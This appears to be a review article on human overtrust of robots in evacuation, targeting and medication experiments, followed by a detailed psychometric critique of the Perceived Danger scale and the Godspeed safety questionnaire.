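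In one variation, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. According to Gizmodo, two of the six people squeezed past the furniture and went in, two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. In the other variations, nine of the ten people must have followed the robot.

The experiment measured real behaviour, so it is stronger evidence than a rating of trust. But nobody had chosen an exit before the robot pointed to one, so it is uncertain how many people gave up a plan of their own. Following the robot may not have been a mistake either, because the marked exit lay beyond a smoky hallway and a building's emergency robot might well have information about a safer way out. Only the suggestion to enter the dark room was clearly bad, and six people are too few to estimate how often anyone would accept it.

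*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports on a larger physical experiment, in which 95.28% of participants followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit when a smoke alarm went off unexpectedly. The experiment had 112 participants, but no whole number of them equals 95.28%. The figure matches 101 of 106, so the researchers probably left out six people.

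*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail on what appears to be one part of the same project. A remote-controlled robot with two arms led each of 14 people to a desk. Four minutes later, an alarm went off, and the robot gestured towards the door and led the way out. Twelve of the 14 followed. Both exits had signs, and the researchers gave people no reason to prefer either one. People therefore had little to lose by following the robot, so the high rates of following in this project are better evidence of cooperation than of overtrust.

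### Mistakes matter more on a screen

Virtual evacuations have produced much lower rates. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) summarises an online experiment in which participants walked through a simulated building. A robot guided them to a meeting room, making mistakes on the way for some participants. When an emergency then began, the robot offered to guide them to an exit on the right. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. Either one robot led them all the way, or a series of robots stood at junctions and pointed.

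| Situation | Followed a robot that led all the way | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

A mistake lowered the rate by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd and by at least 33 points when there was one. People may have tolerated a flawed guide until they had a better one. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also reports that most people in a simulation followed the crowd instead of the robot. A drone operator whose colleagues all disagree with the machine might similarly side with them, though none of the drone experiments included colleagues.

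Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the physical and virtual results. If 60% of people followed a robot after seeing it make a mistake, as in the online experiment, the probability that all 13 people in the smoke-filled building who had seen a mistake would follow it would be about 1 in 770. Georgia Tech Research Institute mentions the same contrast with its earlier simulations, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

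In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had participants decide in each of two rounds of a virtual maze whether to use a robot guide, and rate their trust in it. The robot performed badly in two of the three conditions. Another virtual evacuation, with 319 participants, tested how a robot could regain trust. Apologising or promising to do better worked when the robot did so while asking people to follow it again, but not when it did so straight after the mistake.

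Fear may be one reason people in a real building were more forgiving. Wagner argues that emergencies trigger fight-or-flight responses that change how people make decisions, and that a simulation may not be convincing enough to trigger them. In the patrol simulation, anxiety and trust were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), but the students were only mildly anxious, averaging 2.6 out of 5 even in the most dangerous scenes. Another possible reason is that the physical robot was close by and brightly lit, while the marked exit lay beyond the smoke. Wagner's attempts to confirm simulation results with physical experiments have had mixed success.

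### Gunfire in virtual reality

Researchers cannot stage a convincing shooting without badly frightening people, so they have turned to virtual reality. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which people wear a headset and walk using special shoes. They first meet a physical robot in the laboratory, then see a virtual version of it in a simulation of the same room. The robot leads them through several buildings, and in the last one either a fire breaks out or a gunman enters. The researchers predicted that people would tend to follow the robot even when this put them in more danger.

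Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), added a condition that the 2016 fire experiment lacked, in which the robot announces an emergency and shuts down, to show what people do without its advice. In the other two conditions, a humanoid or a less humanlike robot tells people to hide when they could escape through nearby exits. Finally, it tries to lead them to a distant exit close to the gunman, although they have seen others flee to safety through nearer ones.

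The design also addresses the objection that people follow the robot because they think the game requires it. Before the attack, the robot encourages participants to explore on their own and tells them they can use any exit. It also makes two obvious navigation errors to show that it is fallible. Holbrook and colleagues then measure overtrust by the extent to which participants follow its bad recommendations in the simulation, not by how much they say they trust it.

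Their paper describes the method but does not report how often people followed the robot. In the interview with UC Merced, Holbrook adds that robots in the laboratory's simulations led people past clearly marked exits. The interview gives no comparison rate for the study in which more than half delayed their escape. Many people might hide from a gunman anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the robot caused.

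Participants in these scenarios hear the shots and see someone die, so they have no doubt about who is dangerous. The robot influences how they respond to the threat, which makes the experiments closer to use-of-force decisions than to threat identification, except that participants can only run or hide.

In another virtual shooting, the participants played the attacker. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reports that a robot that approached aggressively with lights and smoke reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot. The robot worked by getting in the way, so the result shows that a machine can reduce violence without changing anyone's judgement, but it is not evidence of deference. Kennesaw State University's *New research examines trust in AI as first responders train* (2026) describes ongoing research on how emergency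 responders perform with a robot teammate in virtual reality.

### Belief in competence or obedience to authority

People might follow a robot because they think its judgement is better than theirs, or because it seems to be in charge. An operator who trusts the robot's judgement will change their identification of a target from "civilian" to "enemy" and may then fire, while one who merely obeys might fire still thinking that the target is a civilian. Showing operators the robot's error rate could help the first but might do nothing for the second.

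Wagner, one of the researchers on the 2016 fire experiment, thought people believed that robots "know more about the world than they really do". The team also surmised that the robot had become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the team's concern that people "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" after seeing it fail. Most participants said afterwards that they followed the robot because they thought it knew more than they did or that nobody would program it to lead people astray.

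People who followed the robot after seeing it make mistakes were not necessarily being obedient, since they may have thought that a robot could get lost on the way to a meeting room and still know where the fire exits were. The dark room is a better test of obedience because people could see the error when they had to decide. It is hard to explain why two people went in and two stood waiting by belief in the robot's competence alone, although those who waited may have been confused or may have suspected that the fire wasn't real. All six said later that they would not trust the robot again.

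In an experiment at a university dormitory, a robot waited at a locked door and asked people to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it was carrying food. Fifteen people suspected that it might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. Given what they knew, they were right to see a possible threat, but this had almost no effect on what they did. However, the robot had no authority over them and gave no advice, so they may have been polite, or thought a bomb too unlikely to justify refusing.

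In the medication study, *Who Should I Believe?*, participants watched a robot tell a fictional patient to take a pill an hour earlier than the patient remembered. Of the 166 who sided with either the robot or the patient's memory, 113 (68%) chose the robot. When the robot gave no detailed explanation, half of the participants thought the patient had made a mistake. When it showed its records, only 22% thought so, and more suspected that somebody had altered the schedule. On average, though, the explanation made no detectable difference to which time participants chose. Participants were stating a choice on someone else's behalf, and taking a pill an hour early may have seemed harmless.

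Studies designed to test obedience to robots have reached different conclusions about the value of authority. *Robots in the moral loop* cites Grzyb and colleagues (2023), who found that participants obeyed robot authority figures about as much as human ones. It also cites Saunderson and Nejat (2021), who concluded that robots should avoid authority if they want to be persuasive. Both findings can be true, because people can obey an order without changing their minds.

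At most 8% of the cadets' written explanations amounted to just following the adviser, with no detectable difference between the robot and human advisers. However, people do not always report their own motives accurately. Wagner reports that recordings of evacuees' movements often conflicted with their accounts of their own behaviour.

The drone experiments suggest that people deferred because they believed the robot was competent, since those who rated it as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. Volunteers also reversed their identifications and their decisions about whether to fire at almost the same rate. If they had mainly been obeying, many would probably have kept their own identification and followed the robot only on whether to fire. Some may have gone along with the robot on both decisions without believing it, but people reversed nearly as often with the robot that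 only displayed text.

The evacuation experiments varied how well the robot performed but not how much authority it had, so they cannot show how far people followed it out of obedience. Designers of evacuation robots may want to keep that obedience. Wagner recommends that such a robot "act and be seen as an authority figure", because people often hesitate to leave a burning building and lose time that could save them. If a robot advising on targets had the same commanding manner, its operator would find it harder to refuse a bad strike. Holbrook's laboratory is now studying whether people feel less responsible for what happens when a robot seems to be in charge.

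## How a scale of perceived robot danger is built and tested

Many of the patrol and evacuation studies relied on questionnaires, which are useful only if the questions measure what the researchers think they measure. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,464 conference papers on human-robot interaction from 2015 to 2021. Of these, 889 used rating scales, and 815 of those relied on custom scales, which researchers write or alter for their own study without first testing whether they work.

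Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, tested a questionnaire on how dangerous a robot seems. They wanted one because people may refuse help from a robot that seems dangerous, even if it does the task well. For example, an older person may not let a home robot cut up their food if it moves too fast while holding the knife.

The scale measures how dangerous a robot seems to be to someone near it. A drone operator who judges whether a photograph shows enemy fighters is assessing the target instead, and could find it threatening while considering the robot harmless.

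### Is danger the reverse of safety?

Molan and colleagues define perceived danger as "the anticipation of harmful consequences of the actual or imagined interaction with another entity". They left safety out of the definition to avoid circularity, because the Godspeed questionnaire defines perceived safety partly as the level of danger a person perceives.

They also argue that safety and danger are not direct opposites. In their view, safety is a passive feeling that people rarely notice until they start to feel unsafe, while danger is vivid and hard to ignore. Someone who perceives no danger therefore may not actively feel safe.

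This argument shows only that people notice one more readily than the other, not that the two are separate. People rarely notice silence until a noise starts, yet silence is still the absence of noise. A better reason to separate them is that how at ease people feel doesn't always match how much harm they expect. A factory worker may be relaxed beside a robot arm that they know could crush them, and a visitor may be nervous around a robot that they know is harmless. Neither could give a good answer on a single scale from "safe" to "dangerous", like the one in *Cuddle-Fish* (2025), a study of a soft flying robot.

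### Writing the questions

Molan and colleagues took questions from earlier questionnaires about robots and other hazards, and wrote more to fit their own definition of perceived danger. They aimed to cover emotions, the risk of physical harm, impressions of the robot's actions, and mental readiness. Most existing measures covered mainly emotions. After several rounds of internal review, they had 22 questions, such as "How nervous would you feel?" and "How severely might you be injured?", each with six possible answers from "not at all" to "extremely".

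The researchers do not mention asking members of the public what makes a robot seem dangerous. Their statistics can show which of the 22 questions belong together, but not which kinds of danger the questions miss. For instance, none of the questions is about being watched or recorded, or about harm to other people.

In the first experiment, 340 adults each watched one of four online videos of a robot with a person. In one, a large robotic arm flipped someone in a chair upside down and launched them out of it. In another, a four-legged robot came round a corner towards an oncoming person, and the video stopped before any collision. The other two showed a robot touching a girl's cheeks and a robot grabbing a ball that someone was holding. Participants answered all 22 questions as if they were the person in the video. The sample had about 15 participants per question, above the common minimum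 of ten.

### Finding groups in the answers

Exploratory factor analysis starts from the correlations between every pair of questions and looks for a few hidden variables, known as factors, that would account for them. If people who expect to feel nervous also expect to feel anxious and stressed, a single factor may lie behind all three answers. The loading of a question is how strongly its answers depend on a factor. With one factor and standardised scores, the model for each question is:

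answer = loading × factor + remainder

A loading of 0.8 means the factor accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the answers. The remaining 36% comes from other sources, including random error.

Molan and colleagues used two methods to decide how many factors to look for. Velicer's test picks the number that leaves the least correlation between questions unexplained. The comparison data method simulates answers from different numbers of factors and checks which simulation is most like the real answers. Both methods indicated four factors, which together accounted for 84% of the variation.

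| Factor | Questions | Highest loadings | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective states | 9 | Nervous, anxious, stressed | 34% |
| Physical vulnerability | 7 | Exposure to injury, likelihood of pain, severity of injury | 27% |
| Ominousness | 3 | Menacing, threatening, intimidating | 13% |
| Cognitive readiness | 3 | Alert, vigilant, cautious | 10% |

The question about nervousness had a loading of 1.00 on the emotional factor, but that does not make the two identical. Because Molan and colleagues allowed the factors to correlate, the loadings behave like regression weights, which can reach or exceed 1.

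The groups are reassuringly close to the four areas the researchers had planned to cover, but wording may have helped produce them. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* warns that questions with parallel wording or overlapping content can look like a separate subscale. All three ominousness questions take the form "How … was the robot?", and all three readiness questions take the form "How … would you be?". Wording cannot fully explain the groups, though, because "How dangerous was the robot?" was grouped with the questions about injury and pain instead of with "How menacing was the robot?".

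The four factors also correlated strongly with each other, from 0.59 for ominousness and cognitive readiness to 0.81 for affective states and physical vulnerability. The higher figure means that people who expected to be hurt usually expected to be frightened as well.

Some of this overlap probably comes from the choice of videos. Molan and colleagues picked them to cover a range of danger and appear to have analysed all the answers together. People who watched the robot launch someone out of a chair would tend to give high answers to every question, and people who watched the ball game would tend to give low ones. Suppose two questions correlate at 0.5 among people who saw the same video, and half the variation in each comes from differences between videos that affect both questions equally. The two questions would then correlate at 0.75 over the whole sample.

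### One danger or four

Factors that correlate at up to 0.81 could be aspects of a single thing, even though both methods had found four. Molan and colleagues reconciled the two findings with a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor and on one specific factor:

answer = g × danger + s × specific factor + remainder

Here g and s are the question's two loadings. The general factor, perceived danger, influences the answers to all the questions. Each specific factor influences only the answers to its own group of questions and is uncorrelated with the general factor, so it covers only what those answers share beyond their link to danger. If someone finds a robot more menacing, threatening and intimidating than their overall sense of danger would predict, the ominousness factor accounts for the excess.

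The researchers then shortened the scale, because people are more likely to complete short questionnaires. They dropped "How vulnerable to harm would you be?", which loaded on two factors, and kept the three questions that loaded highest on each factor, 12 in total.

This rule reduced the share of emotional questions from 41% (nine of 22) to 25% and raised the share of readiness questions from 14% to 25%. Averaging the 12 answers therefore gives alertness as much weight as the risk of injury. Yet a person might watch a robot closely because it is new to them, without expecting any harm.

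The rule also removed "How dangerous was the robot?", which had a loading of 0.65, lower than those of the questions about injury and pain. This left the Perceived Danger scale without a direct question about danger.

### Checking the structure with new people

Exploratory analysis will find some pattern in almost any set of answers, so researchers usually test the pattern on different people next. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify in advance which questions belong to which factors and measure how well that model reproduces the new answers. Molan and colleagues recruited another 159 adults, showed each of them one of four new videos and compared three models.

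They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and L is the probability of the observed answers under the model. A lower AIC is better. Adding a quantity never worsens a model's fit to the data, so the first term adds a penalty of two points for each one. The middle column below gives the total number of loadings, remainders and correlations between factors in the standard form of each model.

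| Model | Quantities estimated | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 24 | 5473.3 |
| Four correlated factors | 30 | 5176.0 |
| Bifactor | 36 | 5154.5 |

The bifactor model had the lowest AIC, and its other measures of fit were also excellent. But nearly all of the improvement came from splitting the questions into four groups, which lowered the AIC by 297 points. Adding a general factor lowered it by another 21.5. Molan and colleagues treat any difference of two or more points as statistically significant, but that threshold is a rule of thumb for comparing models, not a significance test.

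A bifactor model may also fit best when it is wrong. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022), in *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality*, explain that it is flexible enough to fit many kinds of data, including random noise. The AIC penalizes a model for the number of quantities it estimates but not for this flexibility. Greene and colleagues simulated answers from a correlated-factors model, adding small complications that neither it nor the bifactor model included, and the bifactor model usually fitted better. Bader and Moshagen hold that the fit measures worked correctly because they identified the model closest to the data. Greene and colleagues reply that the closest model does not necessarily describe correctly what produced the data.

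Experience with intelligence tests suggests that a better fit for the bifactor model is not very informative. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that the bifactor model fit better than the higher-order model in 164 of 166 comparisons. In a higher-order model, a general factor influences the specific factors, which in turn influence the answers. *Development and initial psychometric evaluation of the LA-Mental Health Scale* reports tests of both models on a scale with similarly high correlations between its factors. Molan and colleagues do not report testing a higher-order model, which would describe danger as a cause of fear, vulnerability, ominousness and alertness.

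Either model lets researchers average the 12 answers into a total score, so the choice matters little unless they want to use one group of three questions on its own, as Molan and colleagues suggest. They propose the readiness questions for military settings, where people near a robot need to stay alert. A high score on those three questions could mean that a soldier was unusually alert or that the robot seemed dangerous in general.

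### Reliability

A reliable measurement gives similar results under similar conditions. Researchers most often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which requires people to answer the questions only once. Splitting the questions into two halves shows how closely people's scores on one half match their scores on the other. *We Can Do Better*, a primer on writing scales, explains that alpha is roughly the average result over all possible splits.

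For standardised answers, alpha depends only on the number of questions, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With 12 questions and an average correlation of 0.61, alpha is 7.32/7.71, or about 0.95, as in the second experiment. Adding questions raises alpha even if the new questions are no better than the existing ones, because random errors in individual answers tend to cancel out in the total.

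Alpha assumes that all the questions reflect the same thing to the same degree. Omega is more flexible and uses the loadings instead. Omega total is the share of the variation in total scores that comes from the general and specific factors together, while omega hierarchical is the share that comes from the general factor alone.

Suppose, for example, that every question has a loading of 0.75 on danger and 0.5 on its specific factor. The variation in the sum of the 12 answers then has three parts:

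- General factor: (12 × 0.75)² = 81
- Specific factors: 4 × (3 × 0.5)² = 9
- Remainders: 12 × (1 − 0.75² − 0.5²) = 2.25

Omega total is 90/92.25, or 0.98, and omega hierarchical is 81/92.25, or 0.88. The general factor dominates because its loadings add up across all 12 questions, while those of each specific factor add up across only three. The average correlation in this example is 0.61, so the loadings in the second experiment were probably similar.

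The table shows the published reliability figures and the average correlation that each alpha implies. Experiments 3a and 3b are the two halves of the third experiment.

| Experiment | Questions | Alpha | Implied average correlation | Omega total | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 3a | 12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
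| 3b | 12 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

An alpha of 0.99 can be a warning sign, because a value above 0.90 may mean that some questions repeat each other in different words (Tavakol and Dennick, 2011, *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*). The 22-question version asked people how scared and how frightened they would feel, which is nearly the same question twice. Its average correlation of 0.82 is also well above the recommended range of 0.15 to 0.70 given in *Gamified eco-points and cost salience*, which checks its own scale for this problem.

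Shortening the scale removed both of those questions, and the average correlation fell to 0.61 in the second experiment. In the third, the same 12 questions produced higher averages of 0.80 and 0.73, probably because every participant rated all three of the videos with the widest range of danger, so answers to different questions rose and fell together from one video to the next. In the fourth experiment, everyone rated one fairly unthreatening robot, and the average correlation was only 0.43. Tavakol and Dennick advise researchers to calculate alpha each time they use a questionnaire, because alpha is a property of a particular set of scores, not of the questionnaire.

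The high values in the video experiments therefore show mainly that the scale can distinguish an alarming robot from a mild one. They are weaker evidence that it can distinguish a nervous person from a calm one when both are looking at the same robot, which a study of individual operators would need. The omega of 0.67 also suggests that about a third of the variation in total scores for that one robot came from something other than general danger, though 21 participants are too few for a precise estimate.

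The scale may still have more questions than it needs. At an average correlation of 0.61 between questions, six questions would give an alpha of 0.90, so an experimenter who wanted a rating after each of a dozen trials could probably use half the scale.

### Does the score measure danger?

Besides being reliable, a scale must be valid, meaning that it measures what its developers intended. Twelve rewordings of "How nervous would you feel?" would give a very reliable score but measure only nervousness. HRI Scale Database distinguishes several kinds of evidence for validity. A scale has convergent validity if its scores correlate with measures of similar things, discriminant validity if they correlate little with measures of unrelated things, and criterion validity if they correspond to another result the researcher cares about.

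To test convergent validity, Molan and colleagues gave participants five items about personal unease with robots from the General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale, such as "I don't want a robot to touch me". People who were more uneasy about robots in general tended to give higher danger ratings, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 in the first two experiments and 0.24 and 0.23 in the third. A modest correlation is desirable here, because one close to 1 would mean the scale was measuring what people already thought of robots instead of how they responded to the one in front of them.

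The third experiment was the main test of criterion validity. In Experiment 3a, 104 people watched three videos, rated each on the Perceived Danger scale and the Godspeed safety scale, and then ranked the three robots from least to most dangerous. In Experiment 3b, another 124 people ranked the robots from least to most safe. Molan and colleagues tried to predict the rankings from each set of ratings.

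| Ranking to predict | AIC with Perceived Danger scale | AIC with Godspeed safety scale |
|---|---|---|
| Danger (3a) | 511.1 | 607.4 |
| Safety (3b) | 600.4 | 732.3 |

The AIC differences of 96 and 132 points are large, but AIC does not measure how good a prediction is in absolute terms. We can estimate that if we assume the regressions treated each rank as a separate observation. Guessing would then have given an AIC of about 690 for danger and 821 for safety. On the same assumption, the Perceived Danger scale typically assigned a probability of about 45% to the rank a participant chose, compared with about 38% for the Godspeed scale and 33% for guessing. The new scale improved on guessing by more than twice as much as the Godspeed scale, but neither came close to determining how a person would rank the robots.

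The comparison was not entirely fair, because one scale had 12 questions and the other had three. The AIC does not correct for this, since each scale enters the regression as a single score. The shorter scale had alphas of 0.82 in 3a and 0.71 in 3b, which indicates some random error in its scores, and such error weakens correlations. Removing all of it would strengthen the scale's correlation with the rankings by only about 10% in 3a and 19% in 3b, so length probably explains only a small part of the difference in the scales' performance.

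Different instructions may explain more of the difference between the scales' results. Participants answered the Perceived Danger questions as if they were the person in the video, but rated their own emotional state on the Godspeed scale. Someone watching a video of a robot throwing a stranger out of a chair may truthfully report being calm. Half of the Perceived Danger questions are also directly about the robot or the risk of injury, which is close to what participants had to rank. A better test would use the same instructions for both scales and compare only the three emotional questions with the three Godspeed items. Molan and colleagues already had the data to compare those items but do not report the result.

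This test used new participants, but all three videos had appeared in the first experiment, which the researchers used to choose the questions. Reusing the same robots also made it easier for the scale to perform well.

The same experiment provides some evidence on whether danger is the reverse of safety. Scores on the two scales correlated at −0.70 in 3a and −0.69 in 3b, or about −0.78 and −0.83 after correcting for random error. Two perfect measures of exact opposites would correlate at −1. The gap could mean that danger and safety are partly distinct, or it could come from the different instructions. The danger scale also predicted safety rankings about as well as danger rankings, which suggests that participants treated one ranking as the reverse of the other. Molan and colleagues conclude that their scale can measure both danger and safety, which is hard to reconcile with the view that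 the two are separate. Asking the same people about both, in matching words, would test this more directly.

### A robot in the room

For the fourth experiment, Molan and colleagues replaced the videos with Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm attached. Earlier research had found that faster robots seem more dangerous, so a valid scale should produce higher scores when Spot moves faster.

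Each of the 21 participants stood four metres from the robot's starting point. Spot took a screwdriver from a pegboard, turned, walked towards them and dropped it about a metre in front of them. It did this once at 0.5 metres per second and once at 2 metres per second, when it also dropped the screwdriver faster. The order varied between participants, who answered the 12 questions after each trial, now in the past tense ("How nervous did you feel?").

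The average score was 2.09 for the slow robot and 2.37 for the fast one (p = 0.02). Calculated from the published statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.05 to 0.51 points on a six-point scale. The scale therefore detected the change in speed, but the true effect could be trivial to moderate.

The researchers expected a small difference because they had made the situation very safe and told participants so. Spot avoided obstacles automatically, could not travel more than three metres and had an emergency stop button. But each participant saw both speeds and answered the same questions twice, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The experiment did not include the Godspeed scale, so it cannot show which of the two scales is more sensitive to a real robot.

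### What the scale has not been tested on

The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Danger Scale (PD)* rates the scale as meeting all 13 of the database's good-practice guidelines, compared with three for the Godspeed questionnaire. Three of the scale's developers (Saad, Roesler and Trafton) also run the database and helped to write the guidelines. This overlap is a reason for care, but readers can check the rating against the scale's paper, which does meet all 13 guidelines.

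According to HRI Scale Database, a scale loses points when its developers skipped a step or did not report it, so a full score means that they took and reported every step, not that every result was strong. Only one guideline covers validity, for example, and any one kind of validity test is enough to meet it. Molan and colleagues report nothing on discriminant validity, such as whether danger scores are unrelated to how intelligent a robot seems. That check would matter to anyone using the scale alongside the drone experiments, where higher intelligence ratings were associated with more deference.

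The 2024 review *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction* also assesses scales on cross-cultural validity and measurement invariance, which is whether the same score means the same thing in different groups. Molan and colleagues tested neither. A soldier used to working near heavy machinery and a student who has never seen a robot might both answer "very alert", the soldier from habit and the student from fear. No one rated the same robot again on a later day, so the stability of the scores over time is also unknown.

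The range of robots was also narrow. The first three experiments used eight videos in total, and Molan and colleagues concede that these may not cover the full range of perceived danger or enough types of robot. No robot carried a weapon or gave advice. A bystander might see an armed robot as dangerous because it could shoot someone else, even if it never came near the bystander. Questions about the bystander's own injury would then miss much of the threat.

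No one outside the original team appears to have revalidated the scale so far. In July 2026, Saad and colleagues mentioned it as a possible comparison for people developing a scale of rapport with robots, but three of those four researchers also developed the danger scale. Other researchers have kept to older formats. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), a study of physical safety around robots published six months after the danger scale, used word pairs such as "agitated" and "calm".

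Molan and colleagues also warn that perceived danger can differ from actual danger, and that feeling safe can lead people to take more risks. They cite research on new drivers, whose crash rates rose after they learned to control a skid, perhaps because the training made them feel safer than they were.

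## The Godspeed safety scale and its rivals

The most widely used scale of perceived safety in human-robot interaction is part of the Godspeed questionnaire, according to Molan and colleagues. It has only three questions. Under the instruction "Please rate your emotional state on these scales", people pick a number from 1 to 5 between two words:

- anxious – relaxed
- agitated – calm
- quiescent – surprised

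People rate themselves on the safety scale, but they give their impression of the robot on the questionnaire's other four scales, which cover anthropomorphism, animacy (how alive a robot seems), likeability and perceived intelligence.

### Where the three pairs came from

Bartneck, Kulic and colleagues (2009) published *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* to give robot developers an alternative to writing their own untested questionnaires. They defined perceived safety as how much danger a person perceives when interacting with a robot and how comfortable they are. To measure it, they chose to ask people how they feel rather than what they think of the robot, assuming that anyone who thinks a robot is dangerous will be tense.

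Bartneck and colleagues adapted the Godspeed safety questions from experiments in which Kulic and Croft had people rate their anxiety, surprise and calmness while an industrial robot arm moved. Those ratings had an alpha of 0.91 and correlated strongly with people's physiological responses. Bartneck's team turned each rating into a pair of contrasting words and tried the new version on 16 people, who each watched the same arm make 12 movements at three speeds. People felt more anxious, agitated and surprised when the arm moved faster. In absolute value, the correlations with speed were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.70.

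The scale can therefore distinguish a slow robot arm from a fast one. The researchers did not run a factor analysis, which would have needed far more than 16 people. They started with three safety questions and kept all three, rather than choosing them from a larger set.

Their case for validity is indirect. The old ratings matched the physiological measurements, and ratings on the new word pairs varied with the robot's movements in the same way as the old ratings. They therefore consider it "highly likely" that the new ratings match the measurements too. They used the same sensors in the new experiment but do not report the correlation between the new ratings and the measurements.

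### A pair that runs backwards

On the first two pairs, a higher number means the person feels safer, but on the third it means they are more surprised. Researchers therefore have to reverse the third answer, so that 1 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 1, before averaging the three.

A person who is completely relaxed, calm and unsurprised should score 5, and one who is equally relaxed and calm but startled should score 3.67. Without the reversal, these scores swap, so a robot that startles people would seem safer than one that doesn't.

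The error also shows up in the scale's reliability. In the 2009 experiment, the first two pairs correlated at 0.84 with each other and at −0.71 and −0.73 with the third. These correlations imply an alpha of about −1.0 without reversing the third pair and about 0.91 after reversing it, the same as for the old ratings. A negative alpha means that answers to the questions are negatively correlated on average.

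Researchers have often run into this problem. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports that the safety scale's alpha was −0.27 and rose to 0.72 after the researchers reversed the third pair. It cites three earlier studies with the same problem. In the comments on Bartneck's web page for the questionnaire, several users have reported negative correlations, and a reply confirms that some items need reversing. The version on that page also swaps the second pair to run from calm to agitated, so two answers need reversing, compared with one in the original Godspeed paper's version.

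### What people think they are answering

Even with correct scoring, the third pair is hard to interpret. "Quiescent" is a rare word for still or inactive, which is not the opposite of surprised. The translations on Bartneck's page differ in meaning. The French version uses a word for serene, the Danish a word for passive, and the Spanish "not surprised". Surprise can also be pleasant, as when a robot is more capable than expected.

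The 2024 language-model study left the scale out of its analysis because it judged all three pairs a poor fit for "perceived safety". The answers were consistent enough by the standard of Bartneck and colleagues, with a corrected alpha of 0.72 against a recommended minimum of 0.7.

The instruction also varies between translations. The Dutch, Danish, Korean and Arabic versions on Bartneck's page ask respondents for their impression of the robot instead of their own emotional state. Someone who is nervous beside a slow, placid robot would have reason to choose "calm" in Danish and "agitated" in English.

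The 2009 paper may have encouraged this confusion. Bartneck and colleagues advise researchers to mix the questions from different Godspeed scales under an instruction such as "Please rate your impression of the robot", so that participants do not guess the purpose. Researchers who present the safety pairs this way are no longer asking participants about their own feelings.

### Does safety stand apart from the other scales?

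In *Preliminary validation of the European Portuguese version of the Robotic Social Attributes*, Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues gave the Godspeed word pairs for likeability, intelligence and safety to 185 Portuguese adults aged 18 to 35. They describe the internal consistency of the safety scale as unacceptable, which usually means an alpha below 0.5. The surprise pair did not reach a loading of 0.40 on any factor. When they removed it, the other two safety pairs loaded on the same factor as several intelligence pairs.

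Szczepanowski, Niemiec and colleagues (2023), in *Factor Analysis of the Polish Version of Godspeed Questionnaire (Gqs)*, gave their version to 195 people and found four factors: perceived safety, anthropomorphism, intelligence and likeability. Animacy did not form a separate factor.

The Portuguese result is weaker evidence against the original scale than it seems. Oliveira and colleagues presented the questions in random order and asked for impressions of robots in general, not of a particular robot. People who describe robots as calm may well describe them as sensible too, so some overlap between safety and intelligence ratings is unsurprising. The researchers also translated "quiescent" as *passivo*. Their results show that the scale can fail when researchers change its instruction and wording, as many do.

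The Polish result is better news for the scale, although a clear factor does not prove that the questions measure safety.

### The case for keeping it

Oliveira and colleagues summarise criticism of the whole questionnaire by Ho and MacDorman in 2010 and by Weiss and Bartneck, its main author, in 2015. The complaints include unsystematic development, high correlations between scales that should be distinct, and a factor structure that later data did not reproduce. Participants also found the questions repetitive.

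In 2009, Bartneck and colleagues defended the questionnaire as a first step because engineers were already building robots and could not wait for a mature theory of how people perceive them. They warned that scores are useful for comparing robots but have no absolute meaning, and that they did not know how small a difference the scales could detect. They also invited psychologists to test the questionnaire further. *Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (Bartneck, 2023) discusses the questionnaire's merits and limitations after its translation into 19 languages and emphasises the value of making such instruments openly available.

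This is a good argument for a shared questionnaire, even an imperfect one. But the main benefit is that researchers can compare results, which requires asking the same questions and scoring them the same way.

Molan and colleagues wanted to avoid this circularity, and they also object that the Godspeed definition concentrates on emotion. The definition mentions both danger and comfort, but none of the three pairs in the questionnaire is about how dangerous the robot is. A factory worker who is relaxed beside a dangerous robot arm would therefore give it a high safety score.

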